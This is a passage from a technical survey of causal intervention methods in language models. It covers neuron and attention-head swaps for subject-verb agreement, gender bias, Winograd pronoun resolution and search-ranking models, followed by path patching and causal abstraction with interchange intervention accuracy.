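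By that standard, the neurons they found for different subject–verb agreement tests overlap substantially, by 40% on average. Subject–verb agreement also shared more neurons with other kinds of agreement, such as "this book" and "these books", than with unrelated phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected neurons by their activations and checked the selection by deleting those neurons, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from swaps, but they do make it more plausible that structures share agreement neurons.

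### Overlap between languages

Mueller and colleagues found far less sharing between languages. In XGLM, English and French shared more neurons than expected by chance for every pair of structures, although most agreement neurons were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences that separate subject and verb.

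de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, reached a different conclusion about the same model. They studied English, German, French, Hebrew and Russian in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, the encoder that Mueller and colleagues had to leave out. They found significant overlap between all five languages. It was larger in XLM-R than in multilingual BERT, and larger when a long phrase separated the subject and verb.

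De Varda and Marelli left the verb visible and trained a classifier to tell from the verb's vector whether the sentence was grammatical. They ranked neurons by the classifier's weights, and also by a simpler comparison of average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Both rankings identify neurons that respond to an agreement error already in the text. Mueller and colleagues instead hid the verb and measured which neurons changed the model's prediction.

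De Varda and Marelli also compared the top 100 neurons within a single layer of 768, where two random lists would share about 13. They tested against that higher baseline, so longer lists alone don't explain their result. But they describe the shared neurons' contribution to agreement as "not decisive". Multilingual BERT may have shared neurons for detecting agreement errors but rely mostly on others to choose a verb.

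Even a real lack of overlap in the top 30 would not prove that the model handles each language separately. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in a decoder's vectors that controls agreement in one language, then tested it in other languages. In all four decoders, the direction transferred significantly better to other languages than to control tasks, and it worked best between languages with similar grammar. A direction can be spread over hundreds of neurons. If those neurons contribute almost equally, slight differences between English and French could produce quite different top-30 lists even though the direction is nearly the same.

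### How many neurons carry agreement

To measure how concentrated agreement is, Mueller and colleagues ranked all neurons by their single indirect effects and swapped the top 96 together, then the top 192, and so on until they had swapped every neuron. (For the decoders they added 128 at a time.) The last swap gives the total effect. For simple agreement, they recorded how many neurons it took to match the total effect and how many produced the largest effect:

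| Language | Model | Neurons needed to match the total effect | Neurons at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | BERT | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| English | Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| English | GPT-2 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| English | XGLM | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| French | CamemBERT | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| French | Multilingual BERT | 3.8% | 29.8% |
| German | GermanBERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| German | Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 6.7% |
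| Dutch | BERTje | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Dutch | Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Finnish | FinnishBERT | 1.0% | 4.8% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that agreement neurons are sparser in encoders than in decoders, with French as an exception.

The third column offers little support for this. Ninety-six neurons are about 1% of 9,984, so "1.0%" is the smallest value the method can return for an encoder, and the true number could be anything from 1 to 96. The total effect is also often a couple of orders of magnitude smaller in encoders, which makes it easier to match. Mueller and colleagues warn against comparing this column across the two kinds of model.

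The peak is more informative, but it is also an imperfect measure of sparsity. Suppose that swapping one neuron raises the log of the probability ratio by 3, and that swapping each of 2,000 others raises it by 0.0001. If the contributions add up, the effect peaks at 2,001 neurons, or 20% of the network, even though a single neuron accounts for 94% of it. The peak is the point where further swaps begin to reduce the effect, so its position depends heavily on how many neurons make tiny positive contributions. It also varies tenfold within multilingual BERT, from 2.9% for Dutch to 29.8% for French, so any one value is hard to regard as a property of the model.

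Yao and colleagues used a more direct measure, the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that accounted for at least half of the agreement effect both when swapped between sentences and when replaced with average values. During training, this number tended to fall while accuracy stayed roughly the same. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, 18 neurons and one attention head were enough to carry the main channel for agreement. The same components also worked for other sentence structures and for natural sentences from Wikipedia.

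Those 18 neurons shouldn't be compared directly with BERT's 5.8%, because the two studies counted different things. Yao and colleagues counted neurons inside the feed-forward networks, of which Pythia-1b has 8,192 in each of its 16 layers. Mueller and colleagues counted components of each token's vector between layers. A single feed-forward neuron can write to all of those components, so an effect that involves few feed-forward neurons may be spread across many components.

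### Why the peak can exceed the total effect

Multilingual BERT gave the strangest result. For simple agreement, its total effect was close to 0, while the largest joint effect of its neurons was about 340. On average, then, changing the subject's number in the sentence hardly changed the ratio between the two verb forms, but changing a selected group of neurons multiplied it by about 341.

Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that multilingual BERT has many neurons that are highly sensitive to agreement, and even more that weakly favour the wrong form, perhaps because they specialise in something else. When the whole sentence changes, the effects of the two groups cancel out. If they are right, tests that measure only a model's answers underestimate its sensitivity to grammar.

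This is arithmetically possible, though it doesn't require any highly sensitive neurons. In English, the peak came after nine steps, or 864 neurons. If their effects multiply, each neuron needs to raise the ratio by only 0.7% for a joint effect of 340, although their separate effects sum to about 6. The other 9,120 neurons could cancel this effect by lowering the ratio by 0.06% each. A few sentences can also make a ratio huge. In CamemBERT, one set of words produced much larger effects in one layer than in any other.

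The selection of neurons may also inflate the peak, since Mueller and colleagues don't describe a separate set of sentences for scoring the neurons they picked. Even in a network where no neuron had anything to do with number and each shifted the log ratio up or down by a small random amount, swapping neurons in ranked order would produce a large peak, followed by a fall to zero.

However, in such a network about half of the neurons would push the ratio up, so the peak would come near 50%. In multilingual BERT it came at 8.7% for English and 2.9% for Dutch. Chance alone therefore probably did not create the peak, though it could have made the peak higher than it would be on new sentences.

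The effect could also fall after the peak without any neurons working against agreement. Swapping a neuron in layer 4 changes what layer 8 computes. Swapping only the most effective neurons makes the rest of the network respond to a mixture that neither sentence would produce, and this may push the prediction further towards the plural than a real plural sentence does. Swapping the remaining neurons gives them their normal values for the plural sentence, and the effect drops back. The neurons added after the peak would then appear to oppose agreement only because swapping them removes the excess effect.

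Something similar can happen when the measure is the logit difference, so the averaging of ratios can't be the only cause. In the name-completion task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of GPT-2 small's attention heads with values from a prompt containing unrelated names. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68, which was less than the drop from replacing only the 26 heads known to be involved in the task.

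Mueller and colleagues report a total effect of approximately zero, next to a peak of 340. On that scale, even a total effect of 3 would look negligible, though it would mean the ratio had quadrupled. De Varda and Marelli cite earlier studies in which multilingual BERT handled agreement successfully, a result that would be hard to reconcile with a total effect of exactly zero.

A few changes to the experiment would narrow down the explanations. Yao and colleagues chose their neurons on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 192 others, which avoids the selection problem. They also averaged log ratios, which keeps a few sentences from dominating the average. Random sets of neurons are another useful comparison. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) exchanges up to 92 selected neurons between human-written and AI-written texts, then repeats the exchange with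 random sets of the same size. The outcome there is the label a probe assigns, so the experiment tests what the probe relies on, not what BERT does. For multilingual BERT, the most informative experiment would be to swap only the supposedly opposing neurons in new sentences. If they favour the wrong verb form, the ratio should fall.

### What single-neuron swaps miss

All of these rankings are based on swapping neurons one at a time, which can fail badly when neurons act together. Suppose five neurons encode the subject's number and the network follows the majority. Swapping any one of them leaves a majority of four to one, so the output stays the same and all five have an indirect effect of zero. Swapping three changes the verb, but a ranking based on single swaps would place all five among thousands of neurons that do nothing.

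Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for this. For two neurons $A$ and $B$, write $E(A)$ for the effect of swapping $A$ alone and $E(A,B)$ for the effect of swapping both. Then

$$E(A,B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A,B)$$

where $I(A,B)$ is the interaction, which no single swap can reveal. With more neurons, there is such a term for every pair, every group of three, and so on. A list of 30 neurons has 435 pairs and more than a billion groups in total, so nobody can measure them all.

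In GPT-2, for example, some heads have small effects on the name-completion task while the main name-copying heads are working, but take over when researchers disable those heads. Researchers found these backups only by disabling several heads at once. Agreement neurons in BERT could have backups too. Mueller and colleagues mention work by Mycal Tucker and colleagues that found syntactic information stored redundantly across neurons, and say it is unclear how much of the overlap in their own lists comes from redundancy.

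Mueller and colleagues swapped neurons in growing groups, which solves part of the problem because it captures interactions within each group. But they still added neurons in order of their single effects. The five neurons in the example would probably be added late and over several steps, so their influence would be hard to separate from that of the neurons added with them. A large single effect is therefore good evidence that the model uses a neuron, but a small one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

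### Which token positions matter

Positions raise the same difficulty as neurons, since information about the subject doesn't stay in the subject's vector. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) traced this information to the masked verb in BERT. Linear probes could recover number from visible nouns and verbs in every layer. At a masked verb, they recovered much less in the earliest layers, but the amount rose over roughly the first seven layers until almost no uncertainty remained. By the middle of the network, BERT has information about the subject's number at the position where it predicts the verb.

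That information also spreads to words where it has no obvious use. In "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] rusty", a probe may be able to tell from the vector for "to" that the subject is plural. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (2023), Michael Hanna, Roberto Zamparelli and David Mareček examined whether BERT uses number at such words. Probes could read the subject's number from every word in the sentence, but when they intervened on BERT's representations, they found that the model used this information only at the subject and at words that agree with it in number.

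They also found that standard measures of probe quality could not have revealed this without an intervention. Here, different words in the same sentence encode a property that BERT clearly needs, but BERT uses the encoding from only some of them.

Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen (2023) altered how BERT encodes grammatical number at different layers and obtained somewhat different results. According to the summary in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), they found that the number information BERT relies on is at the subject in the early layers, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb in the late layers.

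BERT's architecture largely fixes the two ends of that route, so only the middle-layer results could have come out differently. Those results may still be compatible with those of Hanna and colleagues, because a sentence can contain several words that agree with its subject, and BERT could use all of them.

It is harder to be sure that BERT ignores a position altogether, because another word may supply the same information. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the number information at several seemingly unused words together and find that the verb still doesn't change.

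## Swapping attention: gender bias, pronouns and search relevance

Information about a subject's grammatical number can reach a masked verb only through attention, but swapping neurons doesn't show which attention heads carry it. Researchers have therefore swapped the heads themselves, mainly to study gender stereotypes, ambiguous pronouns and the ranking of search results.

### Attention weights and head outputs

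A head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight and $v_j$ is what token $j$ contributes. An experimenter can swap the weights, the contributions or the whole sum. Suppose that a pronoun attends only to "nurse" and "farmer", and that each word contributes a single number (all values here are invented):

| Swapped | Weights (nurse, farmer) | Contributions (nurse, farmer) | Head output |
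|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7, 0.3 | 2, −1 | 1.1 |
| Weights | 0.3, 0.7 | 2, −1 | −0.1 |
| Contributions | 0.7, 0.3 | 3, −1 | 1.8 |
| Output | 0.3, 0.7 | 3, −1 | 0.2 |

A weight swap changes how much the head takes from each word but keeps the contributions from the base sentence. It therefore misses any head that attends to the same word in both sentences but copies different content from it. For example, a head that always attends from the verb to its subject would show no effect in a weight swap between "doctor" and "doctors", even if it supplied all the information about grammatical number in the verb's vector. An output swap would detect this head, but it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the contributions.

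The choice between the two kinds of swap can matter little in a decoder, because when the prompts differ only in the last word, the earlier words contribute the same in both. In BERT, changing a pronoun can alter what "nurse" and "farmer" contribute from the second layer on, so the two swaps can give quite different results.

Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) uses their effect formula but swaps the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward networks.

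### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used three sets of sentences and two kinds of edit. The Professions set, which they used to study neurons, combines 17 templates with 169 occupations to give 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". The set-gender edit replaces the occupation with "man" or "woman", whichever goes against the stereotype.

The attention experiments used Winobias (160 development and 130 test examples) and Winogender (44 examples), which contain sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The output measure $y$ is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". The swap-gender edit changes "she" to "he", which should raise $y$ in a model that associates nurses with women.

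In GPT-2 small, swapping the weights of just 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of swapping all of them. The first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects came within 11.3% of their joint effect, and Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently. But such agreement is easier to get when effects are small. In GPT-2 small the edit raised $y$ by about 25% on average, and at that scale adding effects gives nearly the same total as compounding them. For example, ten increases of 2.3% sum to 23% and compound to 25.5%.

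The choice of sentences also affects these numbers. For their main results, Vig and colleagues dropped every example with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias development examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. This filtering guarantees a positive average, and even an untrained GPT-2 small scored 0.07.

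### Six ways to score a continuation in BERT

GPT-2 can score "was caring" one word at a time, from left to right. Vig and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two probabilities. With BERT, the experimenter also has to decide what to put to the right of the mask. Vig and colleagues tried three options:

| Scheme | Input for scoring "was" | Input for scoring "caring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | … because she [MASK] | … because she was [MASK] |
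| 2 | … because she [MASK] caring | … because she was [MASK] |
| 3 | … because she [MASK] [MASK] | … because she was [MASK] |

Schemes 1′, 2′ and 3′ are the same as schemes 1, 2 and 3 but add the special tokens that normally surround a text in the model's training, such as [CLS] in BERT.

In this example, schemes 1 and 3 give exactly the same result if each word is a single token. Both continuations begin with "was", so its probability cancels:

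$$y = \sqrt{\frac{p(\text{screaming} \mid \ldots \text{ she was [MASK]})}{p(\text{caring} \mid \ldots \text{ she was [MASK]})}}$$

Scheme 2 adds another factor, because the probability of "was" depends on whether "caring" or "screaming" follows it. Schemes 1 and 3 can differ only if the continuations start with different words or have more than two tokens.

The square root also makes effects look smaller. A 30% rise in $y$ means a 69% rise in the ratio between "screaming" and "caring". Effects on Winobias therefore aren't on the same scale as effects on Professions, where the model predicts a single pronoun.

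The total effects for the five encoders were as follows. The first six columns are for the filtered Winobias examples, and the Winogender column uses scheme 2′.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1′ | 2′ | 3′ | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.224 | 0.191 | 0.158 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 16.278 |
| BERT-base | 0.213 | 0.179 | 0.178 | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.076 | 3.675 |
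| BERT-large | 0.935 | 0.744 | 0.950 | 0.430 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.165 | 1.775 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.812 | 0.478 | 0.469 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.436 | 0.191 | 29.625 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.402 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.994 | 1.033 | 0.859 | 0.230 | 1.789 |

For the two large models, the special tokens mattered more than the choice among the three basic schemes. Adding them cut BERT-large's effect by more than half under every scheme and raised RoBERTa-large's. The versions with special tokens are probably more trustworthy, since they are closer to the models' training inputs.

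The scoring scheme also changed which heads seemed to matter. In BERT-large, the indirect effects were concentrated in a few heads under one scheme but not another. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the scoring, or from the filtering if the scheme changed which examples passed. Vig and colleagues suspect that scoring explains why their encoder results agree only partly with those for GPT-2.

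### Do larger encoders show larger effects?

Vig and colleagues report that larger versions of a model generally have larger total effects. On Winobias, this holds for BERT-base and BERT-large under all six schemes, and for the two RoBERTa models under five. But they filtered the sentences separately for each model, so these comparisons may involve different sentences.

The trend reverses on Professions. BERT-base scores 3.675 and BERT-large 1.775, while the smaller DistilBERT scores 16.278. RoBERTa falls from 29.625 to 1.789. Scoring is also simplest on this set, because the answer is one word.

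The total effect on Professions mixes bias with ordinary knowledge of gender, so the reversal doesn't mean that larger encoders are less biased. In Vig and colleagues' worked example, "he" is 0.14 times as likely as "she" after "The nurse said that" and 13.1 times as likely after "The man said that", a total effect of about 93. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the first prompt, and if its ratio for the second were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1, more than three times BERT-base's score. BERT-large's low score could reflect weaker stereotypes or a weaker response to the word "man".

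The study does not settle how concentrated gender bias is in encoders or how it changes with model size. It does show that anyone who swaps attention heads in a masked model should test several scoring schemes or choose a task with a one-word answer.

### Pronouns that depend on the situation

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, mostly avoided the scoring problem by masking the pronoun. They used 200 pairs of Winograd sentences, in which changing one word or phrase changes who the pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but [MASK] wasn't successful", [MASK] stands for Paul. Replacing "successful" with "available" makes it stand for George. The candidates were single tokens, as Paul and George are, in all but 28 pairs.

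Each pair also had a version that grammar alone could resolve. In "They tried to call George but [MASK] weren't [MASK]", the plural verb points to "they", while "wasn't" would point to George. A third version replaced the key word with a synonym, such as "accessible" for "available", which shouldn't change the answer.

The strict score counts a pair only if the model prefers the right candidate in both sentences. The weak score requires only that the key word shift the preference in the right direction, which would happen by chance in half the pairs:

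| Model | Context, strict | Context, weak | Grammar only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0% | 59.5% | 81.5% |
| BERT-large | 15.5% | 65.0% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.5% | 59.0% | 69.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 12.5% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| ALBERT-large | 14.5% | 57.0% | 78.0% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 18.5% | 59.5% | 90.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% |

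People scored 94.1% on the strict measure. BERT and RoBERTa got so few pairs right that they had little successful behaviour to explain, so Yamakoshi and colleagues concentrated on ALBERT-xxlarge. This encoder has 12 layers with 64 heads each. All the layers share the same weights, so head 8, for example, has the same weights in each layer.

They first swapped whole token vectors, using only pairs that the model answered correctly in both the context and grammar versions (58 pairs, judging by their statistics). Swapping the key word's vector in an early layer reversed the prediction, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps had an effect at the mask from layer 6, at other words from layer 7, and at the two candidates from layer 9. In layer 11, the candidates still mattered more than the mask, but in the grammar version the mask mattered most from layer 7 on. Swaps between synonyms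 had no significant effect.

ALBERT seems to send grammatical information straight to the mask, but to spread information from the key word through the rest of the sentence first. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that this second route builds a rudimentary "situation model", the psychologists' term for a reader's picture of the events a text describes.

### Which heads carry the context

To find the heads involved, they swapped four things separately: a head's queries, keys, values and output. Swapping queries or keys, the two projections that a head compares, changes its weights, while swapping values changes what each word contributes. Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant output-swap effect in at least one layer and position after correction for multiple tests, and 11 passed a much stricter threshold ($p < 0.001$). They picked out five as examples:

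| Head | Swapped | Position | Layer | $t$ statistic | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Value | Key word | 10 | 6.1 | Sends context to the rest of the sentence |
| 11 | Value | Key word | 6 | 4.9 | Sends context to the rest of the sentence |
| 45 | Output | Candidates | 8 | 6.9 | Passes context to the candidates |
| 53 | Output | Candidates | 11 | 7.1 | Passes context to the candidates |
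| 60 | Key | Candidates | 11 | 8.0 | Makes the mask attend to one candidate |

The evidence for each head is stronger than the evidence for the sequence. Yamakoshi and colleagues place head 8 at the start of the chain, but the result they cite for it is in layer 10, after head 45 has had its effect in layer 8. Head 11 fits the proposed order better. They inferred the chain from the layers and positions where separate swaps had effects, and didn't test whether one head's output reaches the next.

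The model may also be using simple word associations. For "[MASK] was tasty", "pie" is a better guess than "boat" regardless of the rest of the sentence. A test for this, which chose the candidate whose input vector was more similar to the key word's, solved only 9 of the 63 context pairs that ALBERT had answered correctly. The test can't detect associations that the model forms in later layers, but pairs such as Paul and George are some evidence against this explanation, because neither name has any obvious connection with being available.

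The broad pattern may extend beyond ALBERT-xxlarge. RoBERTa-large had a similar pattern across layers, although it answered only 25 context pairs correctly. In the smaller models, information flowed from the key word to the mask without first passing through the candidates and other words.

### Path patching

Swapping one head at a time can't show whether head 11 passes anything to head 45. Path patching can, because it changes only what one component sends to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the heads behind GPT-2 small's name completion, describes the procedure. For a sender head $s$ and a receiver $r$:

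1. Run the network on the base and source inputs, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run it on the base again with the sender's activation from the source. Hold every other head at its base value, so that only the sender's message changes, and store the value that the receiver would now compute.
3. Run it on the base once more, insert the stored value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.

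The receiver's new value is $r^{*} = r(u, s(u'), c(u))$, where $c$ stands for all the other heads. The effect of the path is the difference between $y(u, r^{*})$ and $y(u)$. An ordinary swap of $s$ would also let the other heads' outputs change, so the receiver might change because a third head's output did.

Studies differ in what they hold fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputes the feed-forward networks, so its "direct" path from one head to another can run through them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes path patching into a way to state and test claims about which paths matter.

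Experimenters usually work backwards. They begin with the output as the receiver, find the heads with the largest direct effects on it, and make those heads the receivers in the next round. Early heads that act only through later ones have no direct effect on the output, so experimenters find them only in later rounds.

### Counting query words in a search model

Much of the work on attention heads in encoders now concerns search engines. A bi-encoder turns the query and the document into separate vectors and compares them, often with a dot product. A cross-encoder reads the query and document together and computes a score, typically from the final [CLS] vector.

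In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) studied TAS-B, a bi-encoder built on DistilBERT. They tested the standard search rule that, of two equally long documents, the one containing a query word more often should score higher. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they added "snowfall" to the end of one copy of a document and the filler word "a" to the end of another. They then swapped attention head outputs from the first copy into the second.

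Four of TAS-B's 72 heads had large effects: 0.9 (head 9 in layer 0), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Swapping all four recovered more than the full difference in score. At the added word, heads 0.9 and 1.6 attended mostly to other occurrences of the same word, while heads 2.3 and 3.8 did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early heads detect repeated words and the later ones use this information to build a relevance signal. They name path patching as a way to test such connections but did not use it.

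Two results make it doubtful that these heads simply count words. The heads had almost no effect on the least relevant tenth of documents. And when Chen and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, replacing every occurrence of a query word with filler, no head stood out. They think the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. But removing every occurrence also removes the word's own vector, and that loss may be too large for any single head to offset.

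*Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) reproduced key parts of the study and extended the method to Spanish and Chinese. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) also applied the method to further search rules.

### A cross-encoder that resembles BM25

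Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, used path patching to trace a longer computation. (They later published the paper as *Pathway to Relevance*.) BM25 is a classic formula for ranking a document $d$ against a query $q$:

$$\sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\, \frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d) + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/L)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average document length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The constant $k$ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$ sets the penalty for long documents.

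The model was a 12-layer cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a small BERT-style encoder. Lu and colleagues took sentences such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and added either "Quebec" or a related word, "Toronto". With the output as the receiver, four heads in layer 10 (10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10) each raised the score by more than 30%. The heads' effects were almost identical for repeated and related words (correlation 0.9996).

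Lu and colleagues traced back from those four heads and found two heads in layers 8 and 9 that spread information among the query words, and 13 "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8. In the matching heads, words attend to copies of themselves and, more weakly, to words with similar meanings. Replacing the outputs of all 13 with average values reduced the mean score of documents with a repeated query word from 5.1 to −4.4.

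Information about word rarity comes from the table of input vectors, where the strongest single direction had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF, a measure of rarity. When Lu and colleagues edited a word's value along this direction to make the word seem rarer, documents containing it scored higher over most of the range they tested. This supports the idea that the model uses the direction to weight words.

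To test whether these parts combine as in BM25, they predicted the cross-encoder's scores from the matching heads' attention and the rarity values. The median correlation across groups of queries was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. However, the predictor had a considerable advantage because they had fitted it to the cross-encoder's scores, separately for each query length. It also ranked documents worse than BM25, with a median of 0.43 against 0.50 on NDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the top ten results.

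Path patching gives good evidence about which heads pass on information about matching words. But the claim that the model combines this information with a BM25-like formula rests mostly on correlations, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas built from the same ingredients might also fit.

### Gender in search results

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) examined five bi-encoders based on DistilBERT or MiniLM. For each of 118 queries, it used relevant and irrelevant documents, each in male, female and neutral versions that should have scored the same.

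In path patching to the final layer's output, heads 5.3 and 5.11 had the strongest effects, and heads 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10 had weaker ones. The same heads appeared in all three comparisons between versions. In the MiniLM models, the effects were smaller and spread over more heads.

How gender reached the final score depended on the architecture. In models that represent a document using only the [CLS] vector, the effect moved from the gendered words to [CLS] in the later layers. Other models average all the token vectors, so gendered words can affect the score without passing anything to [CLS], and the effect stayed at those words.

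Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced score differences overall, but not for the document pairs with the largest gaps between the gendered and neutral versions. In many of those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". Replacing "partner" with a gendered word in the document also removes a match with the query, so these are not minimal pairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry information about both gender and word matches. Repeating the analysis without the overlapping pairs would show how much of the apparent gender effect comes from word matching.

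They also tried to correct the bias by adding a vector for the difference between male and female versions. Adding it to the outputs of the late heads shifted scores towards female or male documents, depending on its sign. When they added it to the input vectors instead, the differences shrank with either sign, which suggests the vector may have worked partly as noise.

### Before and after debiasing

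Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used mediation analysis to study what two debiasing methods change inside a model. One method swaps gendered words, such as "her" and "his", in text and continues training the model on the result. The other increases dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

They debiased both BERT and GPT-2 but describe mediation results only for GPT-2. For BERT, they report only scores on bias benchmarks, which are mixed. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT gave the stereotypical sentence the higher score in 57.3% of pairs before debiasing and in 55.3% and 55.7% after the two treatments. On SEAT, which measures associations between names and topics such as career and family, some scores improved and others worsened.

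In GPT-2, the total effect fell from 2.865 to 2.046 with exchanged words and to 1.858 with dropout. Training the original model to detect toxic comments reduced it much further, to 0.122. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that this training may remove bias. The training may also have weakened the model's general ability to predict pronouns, including "he" after "man", which would lower the total effect without removing any stereotype.

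Jeoung and Diesner's averages also seem inconsistent. They give 3.964 for stereotypically male professions and 30.227 for stereotypically female ones, yet their overall figure of 2.865 is lower than both. An average over the same professions could hardly be that low.

They found the largest changes in neurons in the first two layers, including the word embeddings. But Vig and colleagues had already found GPT-2's largest neuron effects there, so the effects in those layers could fall the most.

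Newer work on encoders covers parts of the same question:

- *BiasEdit* (2025) corrupts the input vectors of words that signal bias, restores internal states one at a time, and uses the results to decide where to edit masked and decoder models.
- *Bias A-head?* (2023) finds that heads it identifies as biased in BERT attend less strongly when a sentence goes against the stereotype, but this test measures attention, not the effect on the output.
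- *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) debiases BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with gender-balanced text and assesses bias through masked-word probabilities.
- Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, removes a few directions from the outputs of 20 heads. In BERT this reduced the average gap between paired sentences with "he" and "she" from 46.0 to 19.1 percentage points, but Jahan makes no claim to a causal explanation.

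A full mediation analysis of the same encoder before and after debiasing still seems to be missing. It would be most useful if it reported the pronoun ratios for "nurse" and "man" separately, because a successful method should bring the ratio for "nurse" closer to 1 and leave the ratio for "man" almost unchanged.

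## Swapping token vectors to test for an algorithm: natural language inference

The experiments on neurons and attention heads measure how strongly a site affects the output, and researchers then infer what the site represents, as Yamakoshi and colleagues did for ALBERT's heads. In a more demanding kind of experiment, researchers state the interpretation first. They write down a small algorithm with named variables, called the high-level model, and specify which site holds which variable. The algorithm then predicts the output of every swap, so the results can show that the interpretation is wrong.

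### From a site to a variable

The first section's example of adding three numbers, from Geiger and colleagues, shows how the test works. The proposed algorithm takes three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, computes $S = x + y$ and returns $S + z$. To test whether a site $L$ in the network holds $S$, the researcher runs the algorithm and the network on a base input, but replaces the value of $S$ and the activation at $L$ with those from a source input. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the algorithm returns $9 + 3 = 12$, so the network should also return 12 if $L$ holds $S$.

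A mediation analysis would measure how far the output moved. Here the output has to move to exactly 12. Even so, one successful swap settles little, because sites with different contents can give the same result. With these two inputs, a site holding $x + z$ or $y + z$ would also produce 12. A different source input, (4, 0, 7), separates the possibilities:

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 7) |
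|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 7 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 8 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing that the output uses | 6 | 6 |

The full test therefore covers every pair of inputs. Write $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output on base $b$ when site $L$ has its value from source $s$, and $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output when variable $V$ has its value from $s$. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, for a given matching of variables to sites, if

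$$N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base, every source and every variable. Three digits give 1,000 inputs, so each variable requires a million ordered pairs.

The network can be much more complex than the algorithm and still satisfy the definition. Each variable gets its own group of activations, and some activations may belong to no variable. The site for $S$ may depend on $z$, as long as this dependence never affects the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, reduces one hand-built network to its algorithm by dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one.

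### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, therefore measure the share of swaps that match, which they call interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\, N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \,\right]$$

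Here $D$ is the set of input pairs, either all of them or a random sample, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

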